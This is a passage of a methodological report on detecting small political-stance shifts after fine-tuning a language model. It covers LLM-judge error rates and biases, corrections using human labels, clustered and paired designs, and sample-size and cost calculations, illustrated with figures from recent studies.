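The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources either. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a news item about the audit, reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers suggest that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. This is plausible, but they inferred it by ruling out other explanations. Coding the considerations in each answer would test it directly. The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change.

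The audit compared two settings of one service, but the company can use the same design to compare a model before and after training. It would ask each model every question twice, then subtract the difference between a model's own two replies, averaged over both models, from the difference between the two models' replies. If training had only made the replies more variable, subtracting the baseline model's difference alone would make the extra variation look like a shift.

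### How accurate are automatic frame labels?

Coding thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The accuracy of the models' frame labels has often been poor or unknown. Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 assign Boydstun's frame categories to headlines in five Pakistani languages. Annotators checked a sample of the headlines for correct language and consistent meaning, but neither check tested whether the frame labels were right.

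*Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) compared human labels with those of Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, for the main frame of immigration stories in the Media Frames Corpus. When the model had to compare possible frames before choosing, it matched the human label for 42% of stories when frames appeared at their natural frequencies, and for 36% when all fourteen frames were equally common. Guessing common frames evidently raises agreement, which is the problem that alpha corrects for. The model most often confused related categories. For example, it put 17 of the 50 stories that humans had labelled as policy evaluation under politics.

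Larger models may well do better, but the task itself is also hard. When ten people chose the main frame for ten of the stories, they gave between three and six different answers for each story. For one story, none of them chose the label in the corpus. This is a good reason to let coders and judges record every frame in a reply instead of forcing them to pick one. After making their choices, the readers saw the model's explanations, and some said they would probably change their minds. A company that uses people to check a judge should therefore collect their labels before showing them the judge's reasoning.

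For *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues asked nine language models to summarise 1,000 news articles, either faithfully or from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each summary as left, centre or right. Of the summaries meant to be right-wing, it labelled 83% of Grok 4's as right, but only 7% of those by Qwen 3, a much smaller model. It labelled most of the rest as centre. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models cautious about taking sides.

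The judge could be part of the explanation. When Gemini labelled 12,000 news articles, its agreement with the reference labels was only 0.205 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, and it labelled too many of them "centre". Openly slanted summaries are probably easier to label than news articles, and Gemini correctly labelled 95% of Grok's left-wing ones. But no person checked its labels on the summaries. A judge that labels mildly slanted text "centre" could miss a three-point shift.

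## Can a language model be trusted to score the replies?

People would take months to label tens of thousands of replies, so the company has little choice but to use a language model as the judge. It needs to know how often the judge is wrong and, most importantly, whether the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models.

### How closely judges match people

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models shift their political stance towards the user's. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and three people rated 100 of the replies on a seven-point scale. The judges' average score correlated with the people's average rating at r = 0.626, so it accounts for about 39% of the variation in those ratings. The 100 replies came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the judges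 probably match people better on typical replies. The human raters were volunteers from the researchers' laboratory in Taiwan, and their errors about American politics may explain some of the disagreement with the judges.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge pairs of replies about invented international conflicts. The two prompts behind each pair were identical except that the aggressor and the victim had swapped names. On a random sample of pairs, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.69 (weighted kappa), not far below the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.81. When the sample also included pairs picked for strong disagreement, the figures fell to 0.50 and 0.75. The judge was therefore nearly as good as a person on ordinary cases but clearly worse on hard ones. This matters for detecting small shifts, because a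 reply that has moved from neutrality to mild support is likely to be a hard case.

Neither figure shows whether a judge will measure a shift correctly. A correlation stays the same if the judge adds two points to every score or halves every score. High average agreement can also hide errors that all go in one direction or that mostly affect one model's replies.

### The errors judges make

A judge that leans left or right might misplace the midpoint of the political scale. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges whose own replies differed politically: Grok-4.1 was the furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges scored three control texts from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one +15.5. The judges' scores for the balanced text had a standard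 deviation of only 1.6, so its offset from zero doesn't seem to come from any one judge's politics. It may come from something the judges share, from the scoring scheme, or from the text itself, since there was only one text of each kind.

Judges may also label strong positions as neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion. By the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed it, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. Many of the tweets they missed were labelled as taking no position. Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Letting the models reason first raised Mistral's figure to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. These models have only seven billion parameters, and a leading model would probably do better. But if a judge detects only 60% of supportive replies, a three-point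 shift in their share will appear as at most 1.8 points.

Biases related to answer order, length and model family are best documented for judges that choose the better of two answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compared one judge's stated confidence with people's preferences. The size of the mismatch depended on which answer came first, which was longer, and which came from the judge's own model family. A correction learned from human preferences reduced the order error by a median of 64%, the length error by 60% and the model-family error by 46%. A common remedy is to show the judge both orders and average its verdicts, but this only addresses order. In one large dataset, it left a length-related error of 19.2%, compared with 5.6% after the learned correction.

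A judge that labels one reply at a time can't favour a reply for coming first or second. If the judge prefers replies from related models, that preference should affect the baseline and trained models about equally, since they belong to the same family. But if the training data contain text written by models from the judge's family, the trained model may sound more like the judge. Length is a bigger worry, because customer-service training could easily make replies shorter, and a shorter reply gives the judge fewer sentences to interpret as support.

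**Noisy text.** In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 replies to questions that invited stereotyping, then asked judges which of two people, if either, each reply singled out. At a realistic level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% to 2.1% of its verdicts, depending on the kind of noise, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B changed 4.3% to 12.3%. Most of the changes were from "neither" to one of the two people, though this imbalance was smaller for more robust judges. Language models rarely make typos, but one trained on chat transcripts may start to write "u" for "you" and drop its full stops. If that moved 2% of verdicts from neutral to support, it could account for most of a three-point shift even if the model's views hadn't changed.

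### From the true rate to the observed rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that decides whether a reply supports looser immigration rules. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of supportive replies that it labels as supportive. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of all other replies that it labels as not supportive. Careful human coders determine which replies count as supportive.

If the true share of supportive replies is $\theta$, the judge correctly finds $\theta q_1$ of them and wrongly adds $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ others. The share it reports is therefore

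$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=J\theta+(1-q_0),\qquad J=q_1+q_0-1.$$

$J$ is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, so $J$ is 0.75. For the baseline model, it reports 0.75 × 40% + 10% = 40%, which is the true share. It wrongly excludes 6% of all replies and wrongly includes another 6%, so the errors cancel. The same judge would report 17.5% on a subject where the true share is 10%, and 70% on one where the true share is 80%.

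An accurate total is therefore weak evidence of an accurate judge. Kotte found that Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the same share as in the reference labels, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Its $J$ was about 0.45, so a three-point rise in hate speech would have looked like 1.3 points.

For the trained model, with a true share of 43%, the company's judge reports 0.75 × 43% + 10% = 42.25%. The three-point shift has shrunk to 2.25 points. This is the milder problem, because the sign is right and the company can allow for the shrinkage. The more serious problem arises if the judge's error rates change between the two models. Write $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ for the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the baseline model's replies to the trained model's, $\theta_1$ for the trained model's true share,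 and $J_0$ for the judge's $J$ on the baseline model's replies. Then

$$p_1-p_0=J_0\,\Delta+\theta_1\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta_1)\,\Delta q_0 .$$

Only the first term has anything to do with the true shift.

| True shift | Judge on the trained model's replies | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | Same as before | +2.25 points |
| None | Specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.87 | +1.8 points |
| +3 points | Specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.87 | +4.0 points |
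| +3 points | Sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.80 | +0.1 points |

In the second row, the model's stance hasn't changed, but the judge wrongly counts 13% of unsupportive replies as supportive instead of 10%, perhaps because phrases like "happy to help you apply" sound welcoming. In the last row, the trained model has become more polite and hedged, the judge misses more of its supportive replies, and a real shift doesn't show up in the scores.

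### Does a constant bias cancel?

Kaplan, in the study that used six paraphrases per question, argues that a judge's bias need not spoil a before-and-after comparison. If the judge adds the same amount $b$ to every score, then

$$(s_1+b)-(s_0+b)=s_1-s_0,$$

and the bias disappears. Fu and colleagues make the same assumption when they report changes in stance instead of absolute positions.

Abboud and colleagues scored all their pairs again with a second judge, GLM-4.7, whose scores showed much more unequal treatment than Claude's. On a scale from 0 to 15, its average scores were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher, depending on the model. Yet the two sets of scores ranked the seven models almost identically (correlation 0.93) and led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Most of the difference between the judges was a constant offset, which cancels when models are compared. The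 offset did vary by up to 0.65 points between models, which is small compared with most of the effects in that study but larger than the smallest one, 0.50.

The results from Fu and colleagues give less support to the assumption that each judge's bias is constant. Their judges agreed closely on the models' baseline lean, with correlations of at least 0.91, but less on how far a user's identity and opinion together moved the replies, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. If each judge only added its own constant to every score, subtracting one score from another would remove it, and the judges should agree about the movements too. Some of the drop is probably noise, since a difference contains the errors of two scores, but the judges' biases may also vary between replies.

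*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when the bias isn't constant. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Because the exam has an answer key, Fiedler knew the true difference in accuracy. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

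| Subject and judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 | $J$ on Qwen | True difference | Raw judge | After shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

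In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's reasoning when the answer was right, but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so Gemma 3 looked much worse even though it was the better model. The difference in raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the correction made the error larger. The correction used error rates estimated from Qwen's answers alone. Applying the same error rates to both models is equivalent to dividing the difference between their scores by $J$, and dividing −12.7 by 0.382 gives about −33. The 95% intervals for all eight judge-based estimates in the table excluded zero, so each would have looked like a clear finding.

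The mathematics results are closer to the company's situation, because the true difference was almost zero and nothing looked wrong with the judges. For both judges, the confidence interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The raw scores were still off by four to five points, more than the shift the company is trying to detect.

Fiedler's models came from different developers and answered exam questions. A baseline model and its fine-tuned version have much more in common, so a judge will probably treat them more alike. Kaplan's argument is reasonable when training leaves the length, tone and hedging of the replies roughly unchanged, though with yes/no labels the measured shift is still only $J$ times the true one. Relying on the argument is risky when training changes how the model writes, as training on customer-service transcripts is meant to do. With 40% support, a five-point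 fall in the judge's specificity would by itself produce the three-point shift.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label some of the replies, the company can estimate the judge's errors and remove them. The older of two main methods, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for the observed rate to get the true one:

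$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J},$$

where the hats mark values estimated from data. With the company's numbers, an observed 42.25% becomes (0.4225 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 43%, as it should.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

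where $n$ is the number of replies that only the judge has labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers that people have labelled as supportive and not supportive. Judge labels are cheap, so $n$ can be huge and the first term almost vanishes. The other two shrink only with more human labels. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 human labels are needed for a 95% interval ten points wide. They also recommend starting with a pilot of about ten replies of each kind, to see which of the two error rates is more uncertain and deserves more of the remaining labels.

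Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the replies that have both labels, and subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label for reply $j$, $Y_j$ is the human label, and $m$ is the number of replies with both. Suppose that the judge labels 41.8% of the trained model's replies as supportive. People then label 500 other replies from the same model, chosen at random. The judge counts 212 of these as supportive, but the people count only 203. The judge is 1.8 points too high, so the corrected share is 40.0%.

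A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human average on the labelled replies and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's average on the same replies. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones, so a useless judge gets almost no weight. The Rogan–Gladen correction lacks this protection because it divides by $J$, which magnifies every error when $J$ is close to zero.

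*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to the company's judge, assuming 500 human labels for each model and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Standard error of one model's share | Standard error of the shift |
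|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| PPI++ | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

If a judge is right 88% of the time, even an unlimited number of its labels helps only as much as increasing the human labels from 500 to about 1,140 per model. With a standard error of two points, a three-point shift wouldn't be distinguishable from noise. Halving that error would take four times as many human labels.

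Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled replies to be a random sample of those under study. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labelled set has a different mix of supportive and unsupportive replies, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly supportive. The company could then label extra replies of whichever kind is rare. Prediction-powered inference works just as well for numerical scores, such as the share of sentences about cost. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not directly apply to these scores because it relies on sensitivity and specificity.

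### Why the labels should come from both models

Labelling only the baseline model's replies is efficient if the same error rates apply to both models. In that case, 500 labels are plenty, and uncertainty about $J$ contributes only about 0.1 points to the standard error of the shift. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a standard error of 2.7 points.

That precision depends on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on both models' replies. If specificity falls to 0.87 on the trained model's replies, the raw labels show a false shift of 1.8 points, and dividing by the baseline's $J$ of 0.75 raises it to 2.4. Labels from the trained model's own replies would show the lower specificity, and using it in the correction would return the share to 40%.

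Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to use the same correction for both models, but one that includes zero is only weak evidence that doing so is safe, as the mathematics results showed. If people label 300 unsupportive replies from each model, the standard error of the change in specificity is about 2.6 points, so the company would usually fail to detect a three-point fall.

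In Fiedler's study, PPI++ with labels from both models did much better than the shared correction. In mathematics, its estimates were −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that contained the true difference of +0.3. In biology, its estimates of +14.9 and +13.7 points had the right sign but were far too large, since the true difference was +4.8. With judges that poor, the method relies mostly on the labelled answers, and this sample may have overstated Gemma 3's lead.

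The company should therefore ask both models the same randomly drawn questions, have people label both replies without knowing which model wrote which, and use the labels on each model's replies to correct that model's share. If it can collect only a few hundred labels, it should present the result as provisional instead of choosing the correction that gives the narrowest interval.

### Cheaper checks on the judge

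Several precautions need few human labels or none, and they make it less likely that the judge's errors differ between the two models.

The company should blind the judge in the same way as human coders, but a judge may still recognise a model's style. The company can test for this by asking the judge to guess which model wrote each reply. If it guesses well, the company can rewrite some of the baseline model's replies in the trained model's tone, have a person confirm that the position hasn't changed, and score both versions. Any systematic difference between the scores is due to style and roughly indicates how large a false shift the new tone could produce.

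The company can also mask the names of parties, countries and anything else that might trigger a judge's political associations. When Abboud and colleagues hid the country names in both prompts and replies, Claude's scores hardly changed. Agreement between masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Claude scored the unmasked pairs again. Masking isn't always possible, because a reply about a party's immigration policy may make no sense without the party's name. If the judge compares replies in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, as it did in that study.

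Using several judges from different developers guards against the quirks of any one of them. The company should report the shift measured with each judge as well as the average, because an average of +2 points could hide a +5 from one judge and a −1 from another. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share an error. All three of Kotte's models softened opposition to abortion, and averaging their results would have left most of the error in place.

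Control texts can reveal a shared error of this kind. *PoliticsBench* used texts that were clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning or balanced, which is enough to show that a judge can tell the sides apart. For a three-point shift, the company needs subtler ones. It could write replies that mildly support looser rules, mildly oppose them or take no side, each in both the old and the new style. People should confirm the labels before the judge scores these texts, mixed in with the real replies. If the judge detects mild support less often in the new style than in the old, the shift will look too small.

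Finally, the judge has to stay the same. A company that scores the baseline model in March and the trained model in June may be using two different judges, since a hosted model can change while keeping its name. It should save all the replies and score both sets in one run, with the same dated version of the judge and the same instructions and settings. An open-weight judge is safer for a study lasting years, because the company can keep its own copy. If a judge becomes unavailable, the company must rescore the old replies with the replacement before comparing them with new ones. Even an unchanged judge may label the same reply differently on a second run, as Mistral Large sometimes did in Fiedler's study, but this adds noise to the estimate and doesn't by itself favour either model.

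## How many questions and replies are needed?

When the company asked each model 1,000 questions and collected one reply to each, it had only a 28% chance of detecting a three-point shift, because the standard error of 2.2 points was too large. To plan a better study, the company has to work out how small the standard error must be, and then how many questions and replies that requires.

### From the standard error to the sample size

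Let $\delta$ be the true shift and SE the standard error of the estimate. The company reports a shift when its estimate is more than 1.96 SE from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. For 80% power, 80% of the estimates must pass that threshold. The estimates form a bell-shaped curve around $\delta$, and 80% of such a curve lies above a point 0.84 SE below its centre. The threshold therefore has to be at that point:

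$$\delta-0.84\,\text{SE}=1.96\,\text{SE},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=2.80\,\text{SE}.$$

This is why Kaplan gives the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. To detect three points, the company needs a standard error of 1.07 points, about half what it had. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so it needs about four times as many replies.

For the exact figure, write the standard error as $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $n$ is the number of replies per model and $v$ is the variance of one baseline reply plus that of one trained-model reply. Then

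$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.40\times0.60+0.43\times0.57)}{0.03^2}\approx 4{,}230.$$

The company needs about 4,230 independent replies from each model. For 90% power it would need about 5,660. For a shift half as large, from 40% to 41.5%, it would need about 16,800. These figures assume that the judge labels every reply correctly. If the judge's errors shrink the measured shift to 2.25 points, as in the earlier example, the company needs about 7,500 replies from each model instead of 4,230.

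### Several replies to the same question

The 4,230 replies are independent only if each one answers a different, randomly drawn question. Ten replies to one question tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering, so they contain less information than one reply to each of ten questions.

Suppose that the variance of a single reply, 0.24, has two parts. Differences between questions contribute 0.072, because the model supports looser rules more often on some questions than on others. Differences between replies to the same question contribute the other 0.168. Averaging $K$ replies to a question reduces only the second part, so the variance of a question's average is

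$$0.072+\frac{0.168}{K},$$

or 0.0888 with ten replies. If each model gets its own set of questions and both have these variances, $v$ is twice that, 0.1776, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1776 / 0.0009, or about 1,550 questions per model. That is 15,500 replies per model, almost four times as many as before.

The multiplier is the design effect, $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variance between questions. Here $\rho$ is 0.072 / 0.24 = 0.3, so the design effect is 3.7. A company that treated its 15,500 replies as independent would report a standard error about half the correct size.

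Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors to prevent this mistake. If $u_{ic}$ is the difference between the score of reply $i$ to question $c$ and the overall average, and $n$ is now the total number of replies, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i u_{ic}\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each question before squaring them. If the replies to a question all deviate in the same direction, the sum and the standard error are large, whereas independent deviations largely cancel.

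The correction can be large. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the clustered standard error of one model's score was 1.88 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 3.5. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

### Asking both models the same questions

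Much of the noise in the last design comes from giving the two models different questions. If both models get the same ones, the company can subtract the baseline model's average from the trained model's on each question. A question that attracts a lot of support from both models then no longer distorts the result. This is pairing, and Miller gives the sample size for it as

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_0^2/K+\sigma_1^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

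Here $n$ is the number of shared questions, and the two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances between replies to the same question, both 0.168 in this example. The new quantity is $\omega$, the standard deviation of the true shift across questions. Suppose it is 0.10, so that a question one standard deviation above the average shifts by 13 points and one below it by −7. With ten replies per question,

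$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0100+0.0168+0.0168)}{0.0009}\approx 380.$$

Pairing cuts the number of questions needed from 1,550 to 380 without a new way of gathering data. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of replies.

| Replies per question from each model | Variance of the difference on one question | Shared questions | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 | 3,020 | 3,020 |
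| 5 | 0.077 | 670 | 3,370 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 0.017 | 146 | 7,300 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 87 | Unlimited |

The last row shows the smallest error possible without adding more questions. Even if the company knew the exact shift on every question in its sample, the sample could by chance contain too many questions on which support rose.

These results depend heavily on $\omega$. A value of 0.10 implies a correlation of 0.93 between the two models' levels of support across questions, which is plausible when one model is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other. If the correlation were only 0.5, the company would need about 920 questions with ten replies each. Miller also assumes a correlation of 0.5 in an example about detecting a three-point difference, and gets 969 questions even with no noise in the replies.

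### Buying questions or replies

Collecting one reply per question takes the fewest replies, but it takes eight times as many questions as collecting ten. Which design is cheaper depends on the prices. If a question costs $c_q$ to write and check, and a reply costs $c_r$ to generate and score, the cheapest number of replies per question is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}},$$

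where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between replies to the same question, 0.168 for both models. At $1 per question and 2 cents per reply, this is 29 replies. The company would need about 190 questions and spend about $410, compared with $530 for ten replies per question and $3,140 for one.

If the company draws its questions from a log of customers' messages, the questions cost almost nothing, so it should ask many of them once or twice each. It should do the same if people have to label every reply, because labeling makes each reply expensive.

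Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure how much noise comes from variation between replies to the same question (prediction noise) and how much from variation between questions (data noise). In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several replies per question reduced the noise a lot. The table shows the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

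| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one reply per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged replies | 8 points |
| Paired, one reply per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged replies | 2–4 points |

Wang also compared two models, trained from the same starting point, on 500 software tasks. With one reply per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. Averaging the results of five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The question noise was about a sixth of the reply noise, almost the same ratio as in the running example.

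All of these data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not describe stances on immigration. Wang also gives a rule of thumb that the variance of a paired difference with one reply per question is about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's average score. For the company, this would be 0.24 instead of 0.346, which suggests 2,090 questions instead of 3,020. The rule works when a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Replies will be noisier if a model often switches between support and neutrality on the same question.

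Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the reply noise. If the model has a 43% chance of answering "looser" and a 57% chance of answering "stricter", it will always answer "stricter" at temperature zero. The replies to each question become consistent, but the average scores then differ more between questions. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains after unlimited replies, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the overall average, so the company's result may not reflect how the model behaves for its customers.

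When a closed question is answered in a single token, the company can read that token's probability if the service provides it. This is equivalent to collecting unlimited replies, so it removes the reply noise without changing the temperature.

### Total evaluation error

The calculations so far treat the judge and its instructions as given. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called total evaluation error that includes them. It describes each score as a sum:

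$$Y=\mu+\alpha_i+\rho_v+\tau_h+\lambda_m+\text{interactions}+\epsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the other terms are the effects of the item $i$ (such as a reply to be scored), the wording $v$ of the judge's instructions, the temperature $h$ and the judge $m$. An interaction is an effect that depends on two of these together. For example, a judge may give high scores in general but a low score to one particular reply. The remainder, $\epsilon$, is the variation when the same judge scores the same reply again.

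To estimate these effects, a researcher has several judges score the same items several times under several wordings. The estimated variances then show how precise a different design would be. At a fixed temperature, and leaving out the temperature interactions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac1N\left(\sigma_\alpha^2+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\rho}^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{VMR}\right)+\frac1V\left(\sigma_\rho^2+\frac{\sigma_{\rho\lambda}^2}{M}\right)$$

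for $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeated scorings. More items reduce only the first bracket, which is divided by $N$. The judge's general leniency, $\lambda_m$, isn't in the formula at all, because Messing treats the choice of judges as a decision and not as a random draw. The researcher should report its effect separately.

In the main application, three judges decided whether 141 replies from four models were safe. Each judge rated every reply eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 judgements and cost about $12. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges largely agreed on the overall share of safe replies but disagreed about which ones were unsafe.

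According to the formula, doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, while relying on a single judge would roughly double it. Repeating each judgement five more times would have almost no effect. A design with three judges and three wordings had a 49% smaller standard error than a design with one of each, but required nine times as many judgements. The full set required 120 times as many and reduced the error by only another 3%.

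The company can't assume that the 43.9% figure will apply to its own data. About 94% of the replies were safe, and the interaction's share rose to 87% under a statistical model better suited to such lopsided data. In a second application, described in the appendix, judges scored the ideology of 150 items. When they used a rating scale, the interaction between item and judge accounted for 12.8% of the variance. When they compared replies in pairs, it accounted for about 38% of the variance from random effects.

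Ignoring these sources makes results look too precise. The usual standard error was 43% too small in the safety data and 57% too small on MMLU, the knowledge test. In the ideology data, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 49% of the time.

### Why more questions don't cure one judge's error

In the ideology ratings, differences in how high judges scored overall made up only 1.7% of the variance of a single score, but adding more items doesn't reduce this error. With 150 items, all the errors that average out over items together contribute at most 1/150 of the single-score variance, or 0.7%, so the choice of judge is the larger source of error.

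Adding items narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value. Messing showed this in a simulation where the judge, wording and temperature had sizeable effects. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items, and 5% of the time with 2,000.

A judge's bias affects a before-and-after comparison only to the extent that it differs between the two models. Suppose the estimates of the shift would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across judges, even with unlimited questions. With ten replies per question, the standard errors would be as follows.

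| Judges | Shared questions | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 1.84 points |
| 1 | 38,000 | 1.50 points |
| 4 | 380 | 1.31 points |
| 4 | 750 | 1.07 points |

With one judge, no number of questions can bring the standard error down to the required 1.07. Four judges and 750 questions can, provided that the judges' errors are independent. Correcting a bias that the judges share requires human labels. Using a single wording for every question, or a single training run, also adds error that more questions can't reduce.

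Messing's framework treats the model that writes the replies and the judge that scores them separately, and it leaves out interactions between them. The company should therefore apply the variance model to the difference between the scores of the two models being compared on each question, separately for each judge and wording. Effects that shift both scores equally will cancel, leaving only those that threaten the company's result.

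Kaplan attributed only 2% to 16% of the noise to the judge and concluded that a better judge would barely improve precision. This seems to contradict the earlier emphasis on judges, but Kaplan measured the judge's share by having the same model score the same replies twice. That method detects inconsistent scores but misses mistakes the model makes both times.

Kaplan also recommends using more questions to reduce the noise. Since randomness in the models' replies caused 73% to 96% of it, collecting more replies to the same 30 questions should have helped almost as much.

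### Rare outcomes

Kaplan gives the example of a study in which the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but detecting this rise with 80% power takes

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.004\times0.996+0.009\times0.991)}{0.005^2}\approx 4{,}050$$

independent replies per model, about as many as detecting a rise from 40% to 43%. Rare outcomes do have a small variance. A half-point rise from 40% would take about 151,000 replies per model. But a change in a rare outcome is usually so small in absolute terms that it still takes thousands of replies to detect.

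With 1,000 replies per model, the company would expect about four misaligned replies before the training and nine after. It would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the change. The evidence would be even weaker if those nine replies all came from one or two questions.

The judge's false alarms also matter more when real cases are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies, it will produce about ten false cases per thousand, which is more than the number of real ones. With so few flagged replies, people can check them all.

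Outcomes near 100% have the same small variance as outcomes near 0%. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time. The smallest change the same design could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points in models that gave that answer 63% to 85% of the time.

### Pilots and simulations

The company can't know the variances in advance, so it should estimate them in a pilot study. For the variance model, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, or about 450 model calls, with at least two judges on some of the items. The pilot should use the company's own models, because applying one model's variances to another gave errors of 55% to 154% in Messing's simulations, although the calculation still usually identified the most useful improvement.

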